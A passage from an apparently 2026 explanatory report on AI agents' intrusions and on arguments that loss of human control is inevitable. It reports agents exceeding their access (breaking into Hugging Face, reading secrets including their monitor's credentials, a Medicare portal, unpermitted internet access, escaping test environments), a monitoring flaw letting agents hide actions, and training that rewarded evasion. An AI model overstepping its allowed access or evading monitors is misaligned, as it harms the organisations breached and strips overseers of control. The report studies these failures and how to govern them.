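OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. They produced a 91-page report, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sightings in May, the alert in June and the eventual discovery, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of why it missed the warnings.

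The same two groups tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only 75 to 94 per cent of the activity of OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring. The groups also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of recent actions. The estimates describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

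The terms of this review gave OpenAI a good deal of control over what the public learned. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. Still, the reviewers found serious weaknesses in three weeks, which suggests even limited outside access is worth having.

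Legal pressure came more slowly. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. He may be right, but liability encourages care only if companies also pay for harm they didn't intend.

### Cases that took longer to find

In June, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Their developer learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after learning of it and 10 to 15 weeks after the access. A government can't investigate or warn anyone until it knows about the access, so prompt reporting matters as well as prompt discovery.

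Companies found more cases when they searched their old records. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic announced its incidents, which went back to April, on 30 July.

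The number of organisations doesn't measure the harm, since the incidents may have ranged from a failed login to a serious intrusion. The incidents show that a company can have complete records of what its agents did and still not know what is in them. When thousands of agents are at work, people can't read the records as fast as the agents create them, so developers' control of the agents depends on other programs to choose what people see.

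### Decisions to hold back

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and product work continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI started that run on 28 August and began to release Astra on 3 September.

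OpenAI says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It published no figure, so outsiders can't tell how large they were. Still, pausing its most advanced work sets a company back in a race with rivals.

The next pause was shorter but broader. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet without permission. OpenAI contained it and stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause began around 20 September, seemingly within a day or so of the incident. In July, by contrast, OpenAI's alert came eight days after its agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers.

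OpenAI used those 11 days to have its own agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. Its 23 October statement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes a new approach in which training and testing take place offline. The company reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that would take great skill to exploit.

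The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and much of the work continued in August. They show that OpenAI was willing to accept a delay of weeks, but not what it would do if making a system safe took a year while competitors continued.

A stronger sign of willingness to keep control came at the end of September. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. This time the company learned of the problem from a test rather than a victim, and it acted before any customer had the model. It kept selling the earlier version of Astra, so it gave up an improvement rather than its main product.

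On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pause in August, these steps followed intrusions into other organisations' systems.

| Case | Power to stop | Knowledge that it was necessary | Willingness to bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, July 2025 | Yes | Within hours, from public posts | Only for a brief stop |
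| Hugging Face breach | Yes, at OpenAI. Hugging Face could protect only its own systems | Late at OpenAI, after several missed warnings | Unclear in June, yes from 19 July |
| Medicare portal | Not clear | About two months late | Not clear, as reporting took at least ten more days |
| OpenAI's August pause | Yes | Mostly learned from the breach | Two weeks, with much work continuing |
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes | Quick | 11 days for the most capable models |
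| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Before release, from tests | Gave up a planned release |
| Anthropic's pauses | Yes | Up to about three months late | Several weeks for the riskier work |

These entries are judgements, and the last column is the least certain, because only the companies know what their decisions cost. The power to stop was the most dependable of the three. No agent in these cases is known to have prevented its developer from shutting it down.

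A builder's power to stop its agents isn't guaranteed to last. During the July incident, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that was supposed to monitor them. If an agent had disabled its monitor, OpenAI could still have stopped it, but might not have known there was a reason to.

The companies could also stop these agents because the agents ran on computers the companies controlled. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. If somebody runs such a model on private computers, its developer can't pause it, and a victim may not know whom to contact. Hugging Face had to defend itself for days against an attacker it couldn't identify, and fortunately the owner eventually came forward.

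## Testing the argument that the outcome is inevitable

In the 2026 incidents, developers could switch off the agents they ran. Someone who thinks the outcome is inevitable can accept this and still argue that competition or evolution will erode such control in the long run, whatever any one company intends.

"Inevitable" can mean that machines will take control of information whatever anyone does, that they will do so unless people coordinate to prevent it, or only that they are likely to. A feasible way to avoid the outcome would refute the first claim but not the second, which already allows that coordination could prevent it.

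Few writers claim without conditions that the outcome is inevitable. Blackmore comes closest. In a reply to a comment on her 2010 essay, she wrote, "You cannot gain control over a vast dynamic process from the inside," but she ended the reply with "We'll see". Butler's call to destroy every machine makes sense only if people could still prevent the outcome.

Despite the unconditional title of *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) allows that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could stop the competition that drives his argument, so his claim depends on whether such coordination happens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call the loss of human influence over society a substantial risk, which is a claim about likelihood rather than inevitability. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and *the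 risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a blog post that welcomes their paper, identifies no good solution either. But the lack of a plan in 2025 doesn't show that no plan is possible.

Some arguments that the outcome is inevitable assume what they are supposed to prove. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) lists four assumptions, including that people will hand more and more decisions to AI until deciding for themselves only makes their lives worse. Another 2025 model, of AI that improves itself without human help, assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. This leaves out opposition, so the model can't show that opposition would fail.

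### Controlling evolution from the inside

Blackmore argues, roughly, that machine-made information evolves and that people are parts of that process. Blackmore concludes that people can't control what it produces, because a part can affect the process but can't control it.

The argument's doubtful step is inferring that we have no control over an evolutionary process because we are part of it. Breeders are products of evolution, yet they decide which plants and animals reproduce, and over the centuries they have got much of what they wanted. Blackmore partly anticipated this reply when she counted genetic engineering and cloning as ways people affect biological evolution without controlling it.

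She is right if control means directing everything that happens. Breeders have also produced dogs that struggle to breathe, and farmers who spray herbicides have ended up with resistant weeds. But preventing one particular outcome takes much less control. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox by 1980, while evolution in general continued.

Vaccination eradicated smallpox but has not eradicated influenza. Smallpox infected only people and caused an unmistakable rash, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. Influenza also circulates in birds and pigs, and it changes quickly enough to need new vaccines every year. An AI model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded is more like influenza, while one that runs only on its developer's servers is more like smallpox, because there are few places to look for it.

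Blackmore also suggested that people might end up supplying energy to a larger system, as mitochondria do in cells. *Replicators*, a blog post about her theory, replies that a new layer of complexity usually has to maintain the layer beneath it. That is a reason to expect people to survive, but not to expect them to keep control, since mitochondria don't direct the cells that maintain them.

### Technological determinism

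People had this argument about technology in general long before they had it about AI. The political theorist Langdon Winner surveyed it in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). In his account, technological determinism is the view that a society's technology shapes everything else about it and that technical change is the main cause of social change.

Winner was more interested in how people could lose control without any machine having a will of its own. One way is what he called "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to fit the means they already have. A newspaper might count clicks to learn what its readers value and end up valuing clicks, without anyone there having decided to give up control. Winner suggested temporarily disconnecting some technical systems to find out what people had come to depend on, which is the same idea as a tax office switching off its AI for a day.

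Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes strong determinism, in which technology develops by its own logic and determines social change, from weak determinism, in which society resists but technical momentum still dominates. He considers Kulveit and colleagues largely determinist, because the feedback loops in their scenario only make matters worse. Nobody in it protests, changes their mind or starts a political conflict that slows the process.

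He prefers a metaphor from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People can therefore choose whether to make a technology and then whether to adopt it. The metaphor works less well for rivals, since once one army or company adopts a technology, the others may be at a serious disadvantage if they don't.

Jedlička also points out that forecasts about society, including what people will tolerate, can change what happens. Depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. People who think machine control is inevitable may not bother to resist it, while people alarmed by the prediction may act and prove it wrong. Jedlička doesn't measure how strong the opposition would be, so his objection shows only that the scenarios leave something out.

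### What competition selects for

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and people could lose control of their future.

He supports the first premise with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which closely match Blackmore's variation, copying and selection. AI systems meet all three, because companies use different models, base new ones on old ones and copy the designs that succeed.

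Web browsers, Hendrycks's own example, also meet the three conditions. Internet Explorer became slow and unreliable, users left it, and Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. Users' choices led to better browsers. The conditions establish that some variants will spread, but not which ones.

Hendrycks expects less scrupulous AI agents to spread. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes do better. He also expects managers to stop checking agents that have gone months without a mistake.

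A small calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose careless agents make up 1 per cent of those in use, and their numbers grow by a factor of 1.1 per generation relative to careful ones. Then

ratio of careless to careful agents after t generations = (1/99) × 1.1^t

The two kinds are equally common after about 48 generations (log 99 / log 1.1). That would take four years if a generation lasted a month, and two days if it lasted an hour. If fines and lost customers cut the growth factor of careless agents by 15 per cent, the ratio of careless agents to the others is multiplied by 0.935 each generation (1.1 × 0.85). Careless agents then become rarer, and shorter generations make them disappear sooner.

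Laws and buyers can therefore reverse the direction of selection, but only if careless agents can be identified. If one in three is identified, the average cut is 5 per cent, the factor is 1.045, and careless agents still take over. Hendrycks notes that an agent can spread by being useful or by only appearing useful. Even a developer can accidentally select for the wrong behaviour, as OpenAI did when its training rewarded evasion.

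### If institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues start with two reasons institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately by voting and by choosing what to buy, and institutions can't run without people. A customer has money to buy coffee because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and the share that goes to labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

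If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, along with the influence people have through spending them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. AI would also produce more of what people read and watch. These losses could reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, and people might even grow richer while directing less and less of the economy.

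*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that if AI systems earn nothing, the income will go to the machines' human owners, and governments can tax it. People with money would still decide which books and films succeed, even if machines made them all. The reply also questions how the leaders of a few countries and AI companies could lose power without noticing, since truthful AI advisers could warn them. Its guess is that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

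This reply answers the claim that all people will lose control fairly well, but it is much weaker against the claim that most people will. If a few dozen owners decided what every feed and chatbot promoted, people would still literally control information, but almost no one would have a say. The point about demand also leaves out how much ranking programs select before readers do.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote, regulate and redistribute income. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes count for less once a state no longer needs its voters. Oil offers a partial test. Qatar and Saudi Arabia live largely on oil and gas, don't tax their citizens' wages, and don't let them vote the government out. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. A government's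 need for its citizens' taxes does seem to matter, but democratic institutions that existed before the oil money can survive it.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts the worry into a formula. Institutions protect people only while

AI's dependence on people + cost of conflict to the AI > share of resources that people need

Suppose people need 10 units of resources, and the AI would lose 8 units by doing without people and another 5 in a conflict with them. People are safe because the AI would lose 13 units to gain 10. If its dependence on people falls to 3, it would lose only 8, so people are safe only if something raises the loss from conflict above 7. Control of the chips and data centres that the AI needs might do this. The argument applies only if the AI seeks the resources people have. Someone also has to keep the loss from conflict high, so it matters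 whether that enforcer can be trusted.

Other writers question how bad or how permanent a loss of control would be. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) post *Gradual Disempowerment*, observed that the aristocracy lost relative power in the industrial revolution and that few people now regret it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. By that standard, showing that people will depend on machines, or even that they will lose control for a while, would not prove that permanent disempowerment is inevitable.

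### Two firms and human review

The arguments of Hendrycks and of Kulveit et al. both rely on competitive pressure. A simple example can make that pressure precise. Two firms publish machine-written news summaries, and each can either pay people to review them or drop the review. The profit figures are invented.

| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
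| Firm A drops review | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by dropping its review whether B keeps its own (4 instead of 3) or drops it (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both drop their reviews and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome depends on four payoffs that people can change, so the end of human review was not inevitable, though it might look that way to an observer.

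A penalty of 2 for dropping review changes them enough. A firm that drops it now gets 2 instead of 4, or 0 instead of 2, and keeping the review is better in both cases. Since dropping gains a firm only 1, any expected penalty above 1 will do. If inspectors catch a share q of offenders, the rule works when

q × penalty > 1

They must catch more than half if the penalty is 2, and more than a tenth if it is 10. Customers could have the same effect without any law by paying 2 more for reviewed summaries.

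Employees can also reward careful firms by choosing to work for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies soon became more interested in those practices. He has an interest in telling this story, but firms could plausibly respond this way where skilled staff are scarce.

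The firms might also keep their reviews without outside help if they expect to compete for a long time. Suppose each firm keeps its review only until the other drops its own. A firm that drops its review first then gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. If each round matters d times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to d/(1 − d), so the firm gains nothing overall when d is at least a half. A firm that can drop its review in secret for k rounds is harder to deter, because d^k must then be at least a half. With d at 0.9, the firm gains nothing overall if the other finds out within six rounds, but it comes out ahead if discovery takes seven.

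*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects AI companies and governments to cooperate for this sort of reason. That expectation fails if one round can decide everything, because a company that believes the first to automate AI research will win permanently has little reason to care about later rounds.

### Enforcing a limit across borders

If the firms are instead in different countries and only A's government imposes the penalty, A keeps its review and gets 1, while B drops its own and gets 4. If A's government abolished the penalty, A would get 2. A's government will therefore hear that its rule only helps foreigners, which is true in this example.

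To change that, B must face a penalty too. Its own government could impose one, or A's country could refuse to buy from B or to sell it something it needs. The penalty has to depend on whether B keeps its review. If A's government takes 2 from B either way, B still gains 1 by dropping the review. A permanent ban on selling chips to a rival may slow it down, but it also gives the rival no reason to be careful.

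Countries have restrained technologies before. Katja Grace listed many examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including nuclear power, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. Some are weak comparisons. For example, few companies or armies ever expected to gain much from human cloning. Two treaties outside AI are better evidence of what makes a limit hold.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out costly, and a fund helped poorer countries switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production almost ended. In 2018 scientists reported that air samples showed someone was still releasing a banned CFC. Other scientists traced much of the release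 to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed bad meat. Russia did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

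An AI agreement could resemble either treaty, depending on what it limited. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, and few firms can make their chips. But to check whether a company reviews its models' output, or lets them run AI research unsupervised, inspectors would need access to the company's buildings and records.

Limits on chips would also slow AI development only for a time. If algorithms keep becoming roughly three times as efficient every year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years (100,000 / 3^4). A country that held back on AI might also give up a great deal of money and military power, whereas CFCs had substitutes at a modest price.

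### Attempts to coordinate in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies described the two-firm problem in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

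Amodei went further in September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan, which starts with outside evaluators working inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping advanced chips from China. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

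Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* says neither man endorsed the whole plan. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. For the two firms, evaluators would improve the chance of catching an offender, but nobody had yet agreed on a penalty.

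The US government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. A company that broke the accord would risk its reputation but face no legal penalty.

Amodei thinks the risk of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In November, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people) and govern the pace of AI development more generally.

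He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He is a chief executive who doesn't want to stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, so his claim that stopping is infeasible carries less weight. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Coordination between the United States and China began with talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had announced a new dialogue that would meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for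 testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

He was blunter on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that he opposed global regulation or anything else that could control or restrain AI, and said the United States would not allow it. But he accepted that AI had some bad elements and needed careful handling. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts his opposition with President Xi's call for the United States and China to address security risks together.

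They did reach an understanding on one limit. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes the Chinese state news agency, which said more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions inspections or penalties. A military drone leaves little outside evidence of whether a person approved its target, so compliance would be hard to verify, as it is with the Biological Weapons Convention.

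Competition over chips continued throughout. The United States tightened its export restrictions days before the summit, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

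By late November, companies had begun to let evaluators in and two governments had agreed to warn each other of accidents, but no international rule limited how fast anyone could develop AI. Four months without a binding agreement is weak evidence that governments can't reach one, because the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first scientific warning about CFCs in 1974. But if AI research is as close to automation as the July signatories fear, governments will have less than thirteen years to reach an agreement.
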